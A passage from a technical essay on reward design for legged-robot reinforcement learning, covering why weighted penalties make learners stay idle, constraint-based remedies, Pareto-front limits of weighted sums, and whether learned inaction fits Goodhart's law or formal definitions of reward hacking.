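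In a smaller demonstration, Kim and colleagues needed nine rounds of adjustment with weights, and three with limits, to get a robot to trot without slipping or knocking its body. A slip weight of 100 left too much slipping, 10,000 cut the task reward from 0.96 to 0.78, and 1,000 was acceptable. When they instead limited slip to 0.1 metres per second, the robot's slip was 0.05. This is a single example from advocates of limits, but it shows why a number with a physical unit is easier to set than a weight.

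### Violations that cut off future reward

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, removed weighted penalties altogether. Their method, Constraints as Terminations, trained Solo12 with a reward for following speed commands and more than 60 individual limits. Whenever the robot breaks a limit, the learner treats all later reward as if it might end at that moment, with probability:

δ = p × (size of violation) / (recent largest violation)

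If the simulated robot breaks several limits at once, the largest δ applies. The robot carries on, but its future rewards count for only 1 − δ of their value. Because the rewards are positive, losing them always lowers its total reward, so the robot can't gain by falling.

If a joint uses 4 newton-metres of torque against the limit of 3, and the largest recent excess is 5, the violation is a fifth of the largest. With p at 0.05, δ is then 0.01. A robot that did this at every step would lose about half of its return at the discount factor of 0.99 that Chane-Sane and colleagues used. With p at 0.25, δ is 0.05, and the robot would lose about 84 per cent of its return.

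This method also has a schedule. For most limits, p rises from 0.05 to 0.25 over training, and it is fixed at 1 only for body and knee collisions and hard footfalls. Chane-Sane and colleagues say the rise lets the robot learn difficult skills first and enforces the limits more strictly later. The formula also tightens enforcement, because as the worst violations shrink, a violation of a given size produces a larger δ.

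When Chane-Sane and colleagues set p to 1 for every limit, the robot earned no reward. They suggest that an untrained robot always breaks some limit, which leaves it nothing to learn from. Strict limits can therefore stop learning, just as heavy penalties can. They don't report a run with p held at 0.25, so we don't know how much the gradual rise matters.

In simulation on flat ground, averaged over four runs, their robot scored 683 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time. One trained with N-P3O, a constrained version of PPO, scored 593 and exceeded the limit 8 per cent of the time. The comparisons include only other ways of imposing constraints, not a well-tuned weighted sum.

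The physical robot then attempted stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body, with ten attempts per obstacle for each of four trained policies. It succeeded in 79.4 per cent of attempts. It did worst when climbing stairs sideways, where it often did not move and succeeded in only 42.5 per cent of attempts.

The limits may explain that refusal. On flat ground, a robot commanded to move may keep at most two feet down, which rules out standing still. Chane-Sane and colleagues switched this rule off on rough ground so that the robot could choose its own footing, which meant that standing in front of the stairs broke no such limit. In another version, they made the speed command a constraint, with an allowed error of 0.2 metres per second. Success on the sideways stairs rose to 85 per cent, and average torque violations rose from 0.5 to 1.7 per cent.

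### Preferences without a natural limit

One could object that constraints don't suit aims such as energy efficiency and smoothness, which have no natural threshold between acceptable and unacceptable. A motor has a maximum torque, but designers want to reduce energy use however low it already is.

The constraint studies partly support this. Kim and colleagues left torque and smoothness in the reward as weighted terms. Chane-Sane and colleagues set limits on smoothness, such as 800 radians per second squared for joint acceleration, but such a limit does nothing to make motion gentler once the robot is within it. Some limits also come from trial and error, such as those for slipping and unwanted body motion, which Kim and colleagues chose by looking at training logs.

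The objection has two answers. A designer can often derive a limit from the robot's intended use or hardware, such as a required battery life of two hours or the temperature at which a motor shuts down. EIPO needs no energy limit because it constrains the task instead.

Even an arbitrary limit has one advantage over a penalty weight, which is that it does not penalize small movements. Suppose the learner in the one-variable model maximizes the task term alone but may not let x² exceed 1. The task term rises with movement, so a learner at x = 0.1 increases x until it reaches the limit at x = 1. Under a penalty weight of 1.5, the best policy is also x = 1, but a learner at 0.1 moves back to zero.

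This advantage applies to quantities that are low while a robot is unskilled, such as the energy used in a first small step. It doesn't apply to stumbling or unwanted contact, which are worst while the robot is unskilled. Kim and colleagues' method loosens its contact limit for an unskilled robot, while Chane-Sane and colleagues enforce their collision limits at full strength from the start.

### What the designer has to supply

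| Remedy | Designer's choices | What still changes during training |
|---|---|---|
| Steeper velocity penalty | A multiplier and a cap | Nothing |
| Separate value predictions | The usual terms and weights | The task, from moving anywhere to following targets |
| Stalling penalty | A speed, a distance and a weight | A temporary bonus for heading to the target |
| EIPO | A measure of the task and a starting weight | The balance between task and energy |
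| Limits with a barrier | Eleven limits and three weights | Limits that the robot still breaks |
| Constraints as terminations | A limit for each quantity, and how strictly to enforce it | The strictness of most limits |

The steeper velocity penalty and the stalling penalty require the least, but only after someone has watched the robot fail and worked out why. Ljungström had to notice that standing earned 84 per cent of the maximum, and Rudin and colleagues had to trace the waiting to the discount. EIPO requires a clean division between the task and everything else, which is easy for running speed but harder when moving safely is part of doing the task well, as it is for a robot getting up from a fall.

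Limits require more numbers than any other remedy here, though many come from a motor's specification. A wrong limit can do as much damage as a wrong weight. Chane-Sane and colleagues tried enforcing their posture and gait rules on every surface, including the rule that the body stay level. Solo12 has to tilt to climb, and its success rate on the obstacles fell from 79.4 to 34.4 per cent.

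## What the cases show about weighted-sum rewards

Learners have gone idle under penalties on force, torque, jerky motion and crashes. The table lists the main cases and whether anyone compared training with and without the remedy.

| Case | Penalty | What the learner did | Remedy | Controlled comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous Mountain Car | Squared force | Left the car still | Search that ignores the reward | Yes, 1,000 trials per method |
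| ANYmal, 2019 | Torque, joint speed and others | Stood still | Penalties that start at 30 per cent | No |
| RMA | Joint work, torque changes and others | Stayed in place or fell | Penalties that start at 3 per cent | No |
| Solo12 | Tilt, slipping, power loss and others | Followed commands poorly | Penalties that start at zero | Yes, three runs per method |
| Go2 parkour | Penalties tied to box height | Kept moving | Penalties that follow success | Yes, four versions |
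| 17 simulated tasks | Large or abrupt actions | Idled on several tasks | Task reward first, full reward later | Yes, three runs per method |
| Truck | €1,000 per crash | Crawled | Smaller penalties, larger arrival payment | Yes |
| Skeleton with a prosthetic leg | Very small effort penalty, large reward for staying up | Stood still | Steeper velocity penalty | No |
| ANYmal running to a target | Torque, collisions and others | Waited, then ran | Stalling penalty | No |

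In comparisons that also recorded returns at the full penalty weight, such as the one on finger-spin, there was a better policy than the inaction the agent learned. No study in the table shows that inaction was the best policy available, so arguments about that situation rest on the one-variable model rather than on robot measurements.

### Is the schedule part of the specification?

On finger-spin, SAC learned either to stay idle or to perform the task well under the same final penalty weights, depending on whether training followed the schedule. A specification of the behaviour may therefore need to include the schedule as well as the final weights.

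That conclusion also depends on counting every training choice that changes the behaviour as part of the specification, which is too broad. On cheetah-run, with the same schedule and final weight, SAC learned to run and TD3 stayed idle, but designers don't specify what they want by choosing an algorithm. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) mentions a more extreme case, in which better optimization led a simulated cheetah to cartwheel, with a score so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator.

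One could therefore object that the problem is the learner rather than the objective, because a perfect optimizer would find the best policy for the final weights regardless of the earlier weights. Whether this objection succeeds depends on the final penalty weight.

A schedule that raises penalty weights during training succeeds when the final weights are below the break-even point. The wanted behaviour already scores higher than inaction under those weights, and the schedule only helps the learner find it. Other aids can also help it do so, such as the brief guidance in Mountain Car or Akimov's separate value predictions.

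The objection fails for weights between the break-even weight and the collapse weight. In that range, a perfect optimizer would stand still, and the robot moves only because the schedule left it at a local optimum that its learner can't escape. The final weights don't specify that the robot should move, so here the schedule is part of the specification. This specification is fragile, because a better algorithm could remove the wanted behaviour without any change to the reward.

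Above the collapse weight, the final weights do determine the behaviour, given enough training.

Schedules driven by performance complicate this, because the final weights depend on how training goes. Freitag and colleagues cite another example, from robotic assembly (Leyendecker et al., 2022), in which training on the full reward led to local optima, but raising the constraint weights as the robot succeeded produced a working policy. Anyone reproducing such a result needs the schedule, just as they need the learning rate, but that doesn't mean the schedule describes what the designer wants.

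### Do designers want the highest score?

A designer whose weights make standing still the highest-scoring policy would still reject an idle robot, so they don't want whatever maximizes their weighted sum. The obvious reply is that the weights are wrong, and that the designer should lower the penalties until the highest-scoring policy is one they would accept.

Designers usually do something like this, though not very systematically. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual routine as assigning rewards and penalties, training, looking at the result, and changing the numbers until the behaviour is acceptable. The paper calls this "a semi-blind manual process" because the designer sees only the policies that the chosen weights produce. An acceptable policy may be far from the best one available.

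A wet clutch should engage both quickly and smoothly. One study of wet-clutch control used a single reward and got acceptable results. A later study tried several ways of combining the two aims and found better policies.

Weights chosen by this routine show which settings produced an acceptable robot, but not necessarily how much extra torque the designer would accept for a little more speed. Freitag and colleagues say an advantage of their schedule is that designers no longer need to tune the weight precisely. A designer who welcomes that is very unlikely to have meant the weight as an exact exchange rate between torque and speed.

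A single total also makes inaction hard to diagnose. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that breaks a vase. If the robot learned a single value, an engineer who asks why it didn't swerve can find out only that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower. Separate values for each aim might show that swerving would have added half a percentage point to the risk of hitting the family dog. For an idle robot, separate values would show which penalty makes moving score worse than staying still.

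These cases don't refute the reply that the weights are wrong, because a more careful designer might still find the right ones. But anyone who makes that reply is assuming that the right weights exist.

### Trade-offs that no weights can select

Suppose the imagined robot can spend an episode standing still, walking carefully or dashing. The task returns and energy totals below are invented, and each score is the task return minus w times the energy.

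| Policy | Task return | Energy | Score at w = 0.9 | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful walk | 4 | 5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Dash | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

All three policies are Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy in the table does better on one aim without doing worse on the other. A designer might well prefer the careful walk, but there is no weight at which it scores highest. It scores higher than standing only if w is below 0.8, and higher than the dash only if w is above 1.2.

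On a graph of task return against energy, the careful walk lies below the straight line from standing to the dash. A weighted sum can select only points that some straight line touches from above, so it misses any policy in a dent, where the Pareto front (the curve of Pareto-optimal policies) is not convex. *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) gives a geometrical argument for this.

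The one-variable model has such a dent. More movement always raises both its task term and its penalty, so every amount of movement is Pareto optimal. But no weight makes a movement between 0 and 0.79 the best policy, because the best policy jumps from 0.79 to standing still as w rises past the break-even weight of 2.12. Maximizing the sum therefore can't produce a movement of 0.72, but a schedule that ends at w = 2.3 leaves the learner there, at a local optimum.

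Das and Dennis also explain why evenly spaced weights tend to give unevenly spaced results, even on a front without dents. The weight corresponds to the slope of the front, so where the slope hardly changes, a small change in weight can move the best policy a long way. Designers therefore can't assume that a weight halfway between two others will produce a gait halfway between theirs. Hayes and colleagues make a similar point about a power station, where doubling the reward for output might not double the output.

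So sometimes the penalty terms themselves are wrong, not just their weights. Skalse and colleagues cite a proof by Leike and colleagues (2018) that for any desired behaviour, some reward function makes it optimal. In the example, the designer could penalize only energy use above 6. The dash uses 4 more than that, so at any weight above 1.5 it scores less than 4, and the careful walk becomes the best policy.

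*Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) describes a method in which a penalty is equivalent to a constraint once its weight exceeds the largest Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much the best score would improve if the limit were slightly looser. The designer then needs only a high enough weight, not an exact one, but must also know the limit, which can't be worked out from the original weights.

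Engineers outside robotics also have to choose how to combine aims. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (Frommann, 2026) compares weighted sums with three alternatives on two Pareto fronts, one convex and one concave. Both fronts have known formulas, so the quality of the search can't affect the comparison.

### A robot that walks half the time

The dent matters less if the robot may choose between behaviors at random. Suppose it tosses a coin at the start of each episode to decide whether to stand or dash. Its average task return and average energy use are then both 5. The careful walk uses the same energy for a task return of only 4, so it is no longer Pareto optimal once such mixtures count as policies, and skipping it is not a flaw in the weighted sum.

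Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this for tasks with finitely many states and actions and no time limit. If a policy may choose its actions at random, the set of achievable returns is convex, so every Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some set of weights. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) includes a similar result, also only for random policies.

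In practice, the weights still can't specify a particular mixture. At w = 1, standing, dashing and every mixture of the two score zero, so a learner could settle on any of them. Dashing scores highest at w = 0.99, and standing does at w = 1.01. Lu and colleagues point out that nearly all weights lead to a corner of the front, where the policies are deterministic, and that most algorithms favour deterministic policies anyway.

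Their remedy is the same kind of randomness bonus that SAC uses. The bonus rounds off the front, so a small change in the weights produces a small change in the policy. If the robot receives such a bonus, with a weight of 1, for its choice between standing and dashing, it dashes in 73 per cent of episodes at w = 0.9, 50 per cent at w = 1 and 27 per cent at w = 1.1.

Lu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated walking and running bodies, with five runs each. It scored higher than three comparison methods, but two of those could choose from only five values per motor, which may account for part of the gap. On one body, a bonus weight of 0.8 was too large and lowered final performance.

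Even so, few designers would accept a robot that walks in half its episodes. Hayes and colleagues distinguish between judging a policy by its average return over many episodes and judging it by how acceptable each episode is. Suppose an episode is acceptable if the task return is at least 4 and the energy is at most 6. The coin-tossing robot meets both conditions on average but fails in every episode, since standing achieves too little and dashing uses too much energy. The careful walk meets both in every episode. Hayes and colleagues' own example is medical treatment, where patients care about their own outcome and would probably object to a random choice of medicine.

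The theorem by Lu and colleagues concerns policies that randomize at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that starts to dash with a probability of about 1 per cent at each step has the same discounted averages as the coin-tossing robot. At 50 steps per second, it waits about two seconds on average before dashing. It always moves eventually, but a designer who wants a prompt response to commands would still prefer the careful walk.

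Allowing random policies therefore answers the objection to weighted sums only if the designer cares about averages. Caring about averages may be reasonable for a fleet's electricity bill, but not for a robot that has to carry something up the stairs today.

### Priorities and limits

Strictly ranking the objectives doesn't select the careful walk either. The robot dashes if the task comes first, as in EIPO, and stands still if energy comes first.

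A limit works better than a weighted sum here. If the designer requires a task return of at least 4 and otherwise minimizes energy, the careful walk is the best of the three policies. But if the limit applies to the average return, a robot that dashes in 40 per cent of episodes and stands in the rest also meets it, and uses only 4 units of energy on average. To rule this out, the limit has to apply to each episode or each step. Kim and colleagues applied many of their quadrupeds' limits to averages, while Chane-Sane and colleagues' method reacts to every violation as it happens.

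*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* recommends another rule, Tchebycheff scalarization, which minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal result. If the ideal is a task return of 10 with no energy use, standing falls short by 10 on the task and the dash by 10 on energy. The careful walk's larger shortfall is 6, so it wins when the weights are equal. The designer still has to choose the weights and the scale of each aim, but with suitable weights this rule can find any Pareto optimal policy, including one that lies in a dent.

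When designers combine limits with an ordinary weighted sum, breaking a limit can increase the robot's total reward. Chane-Sane and colleagues' method scales down the reward when the robot breaks a limit. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out that this scales down the penalties by the same factor. Suppose a step earns 1 for the task and loses 1.5 in penalties, for a total of −0.5. If the robot breaks a limit and the factor is 0.6, the total rises to −0.3.

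The lunar study therefore requires every reward term to be zero or more, and turns penalties into bounded rewards for good behaviour. If the penalty of 1.5 becomes a reward of exp(−1.5), or 0.22, the step earns 1.22 without the violation and 0.73 with it. The change protects the limits but doesn't by itself prevent inaction, because a motionless robot earns the full reward for smoothness and low power. The task reward still has to be large enough to get the robot moving.

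### When leniency is legitimate

Lowering the penalties early in training gives the robot credit for behaviour that its designer wouldn't accept. The best defence of this is that the penalties stand for wear and harm in use, and a fall in simulation breaks nothing. By the time the robot leaves the simulator and a fall can do real damage, the penalties have reached full weight.

This defence separates the reward used for training from the standard that the finished robot must meet. Skalse and colleagues similarly suggest treating rewards learned from human judgements or behaviour as "auxiliaries to policy learning, rather than specifications that should be optimized", although they add that their strict definitions weaken the case for doing so.

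The defence largely holds for ANYmal, RMA and Solo12, since they trained in simulation. It is weaker for smoothness penalties, which also discourage motions that only a simulated motor could follow. A robot that learns such a motion while the penalty weight is low has to unlearn it later and may get stuck with an awkward variant, so the starting weight can be too low as well as too high.

The defence fails on hardware, because a fall that costs €50 to repair costs that much even on the first day of training, when the robot falls most. A starting factor of 0.03 would reduce the penalty for that fall to the equivalent of €1.50. Some falls may still be worth the repair cost because practice improves the robot's later performance, but lowering the penalty is a poor way to account for this. It understates the damage, and the reward still omits the future value of the practice. A designer could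 instead penalise each fall at its full repair cost and decide separately how many falls to accept for the sake of training, or do the early training in simulation.

Leniency is also harder to defend when it is permanent. Freitag and colleagues never penalize their mobile robot for collisions, although a collision ends the episode. They found that a penalty mainly hindered exploration and didn't lead to better final policies. Leaving it out is harmless in a simulated corridor, but on a factory floor the designer would need to show that the robot is safe by some measure other than its return, since the reward doesn't account for the damage a collision causes.

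### Is learned inaction a case of Goodhart's law?

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as optimization that destroys the relationship between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

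Regressional effects come from noise. If a proxy equals the goal plus random error, the policy with the highest score probably scored that high partly by luck. Inaction doesn't arise this way, because the simulator computes speed and torque exactly and a motionless robot's score contains no lucky error.

Adversarial effects need a second agent with its own goals, such as the people in the story who bred cobras because colonial officials paid for dead ones. The robot's learner only optimizes the reward it was given, so this type doesn't fit either.

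Causal effects are a closer match. Among walking robots, low torque is often a sign of a skilled gait, but a robot can also lower its torque by stopping, and then low torque no longer indicates skill. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation and compare it to a teacher who changes the grades without teaching anyone. This describes the torque penalty alone. The full reward also includes a task term, which falls when the robot stops, so the total doesn't have to rise.

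The closest match is the extremal type, in which the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at its extremes. Among robots that walk, a higher weighted sum may go with a better gait, but if the penalties are too heavy, a robot that stands still gets the highest sum. *Embedded Agency* (2019) attributes such failures to "optimizing too hard", which takes a system out of the range of typical outcomes.

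The description of a Goodhart effect fits a reward whose penalties are above the break-even weight. Below that weight, getting stuck in inaction is not a Goodhart effect, because the best policy under the weighted sum is better than inaction and the learner has optimized too little to find it. Standing still doesn't require hard optimization either, since ANYmal's untrained policy already roughly holds the robot up.

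Stronger search can show whether a robot is idle because it is stuck in a local optimum or because the weighted sum scores inaction too high. An engineer could keep the final weights fixed and add exploration, switch to a better algorithm, or start the learner from a walking policy. If the idle robot begins to walk and its return under the final weights rises, it was stuck in a local optimum. If a walking robot goes idle and its return rises, the sum scores inaction too high. If nothing changes, the test is inconclusive.

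### Is it reward hacking?

Skalse and colleagues give a formal definition of reward hacking, which compares a proxy reward with the true one. If J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards, the pair is hackable if some two policies π and π′ satisfy:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A change of policy can raise the proxy return while lowering the true one, even if the learner never reaches an optimum. Deep reinforcement learning often ends at suboptimal policies, so any search that tends towards higher proxy returns counts as optimization.

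Whether inaction counts as reward hacking depends on the true reward. If the designer wants the full weighted sum, the proxy and the true reward are the same, so the pair can't be hackable and the idle learners on finger-spin weren't reward hacking. If the designer wants good walking, and the sum ranks standing still above it, the pair is hackable.

The definition is hard to satisfy, however. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same return. For finite sets of policies, less trivial unhackable pairs exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the result for finite sets by adding a condition on how often the policies visit each state and take each action.

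By this definition, the rewards used early and late in a penalty schedule are a hackable pair. In the one-variable model, a movement of 1.69 scores higher than one of 1.19 at w = 0.3 and lower at w = 1. But training on the early reward helps the learner find the best policy for the late one. A pair can therefore be hackable without causing harm, and the definition doesn't measure how likely harm is.

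*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead counts a policy as reward hacking if training on a proxy leaves it with a lower true reward than a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. The proxy must also correlate with the true reward under that base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues.

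Whether the case counts as hacking then depends on the choice of base policy. An idle ANYmal does worse than the older walking controller, but no worse than an untrained policy that only holds the robot up. Taken literally, the definition would also count a failure of search as hacking, because a badly trained robot can do worse than the base policy even when the proxy and the true reward are identical. The paper separately calls a proxy hackable if its optimal policy does worse than the base policy. That test excludes traps because it depends only on the optimal policy, not on what a weak learner finds.

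### Should aggregation have its own category?

One argument for a separate category is that a robot's total reward can be wrong even when each term, such as torque or speed, is measured accurately. The error then comes from adding the terms together.

Skalse and colleagues give an example of a proxy reward that includes every aim and measures each one well, but weights them wrongly. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose true values are 1, 1.5 and 3. The proxy gives 1 for each room, so cleaning the attic and bedroom earns 2 and cleaning the kitchen alone earns 1, although the kitchen is truly worth more (3 against 2.5). In the same way, a dozen small penalties can together outweigh a robot's reward for walking.

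Better sensors or more test episodes reduce the noise behind a regressional effect, but they don't fix a badly weighted sum. To fix that, the designer has to change the weights, the terms or the rule that combines them. Changing the weights alone won't be enough if the Pareto front has a dent.

However, a weighted sum is itself a single proxy, and wrong weights make it a wrong proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant base their account on a single measure and note that several measures follow "similar dynamics". Their extremal type includes what they call model insufficiency, in which a simple formula fits the ordinary range but fails outside it. One of their examples is a low-degree polynomial. A weighted sum is a polynomial of degree one in its terms, so it could approximate a designer's preferences among ordinary gaits but fail to do so for standing still.

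A fifth type would add to the difficulty with the existing categories, which are already contentious. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, objects that the adversarial type is too broad to be very useful, and that any definition that includes the regressional type makes the whole concept very broad.

The case against making "aggregation" a separate category is stronger. Model insufficiency already covers both the wrong weights and the dent, since in each the linear formula is too simple or badly fitted for what the designer wants. "Aggregation" would be more useful as a name for one source of that insufficiency, because it would lead an engineer to check how the terms combine before replacing any of them. It shouldn't cover traps, in which the sum already ranks the policies as the designer wants.
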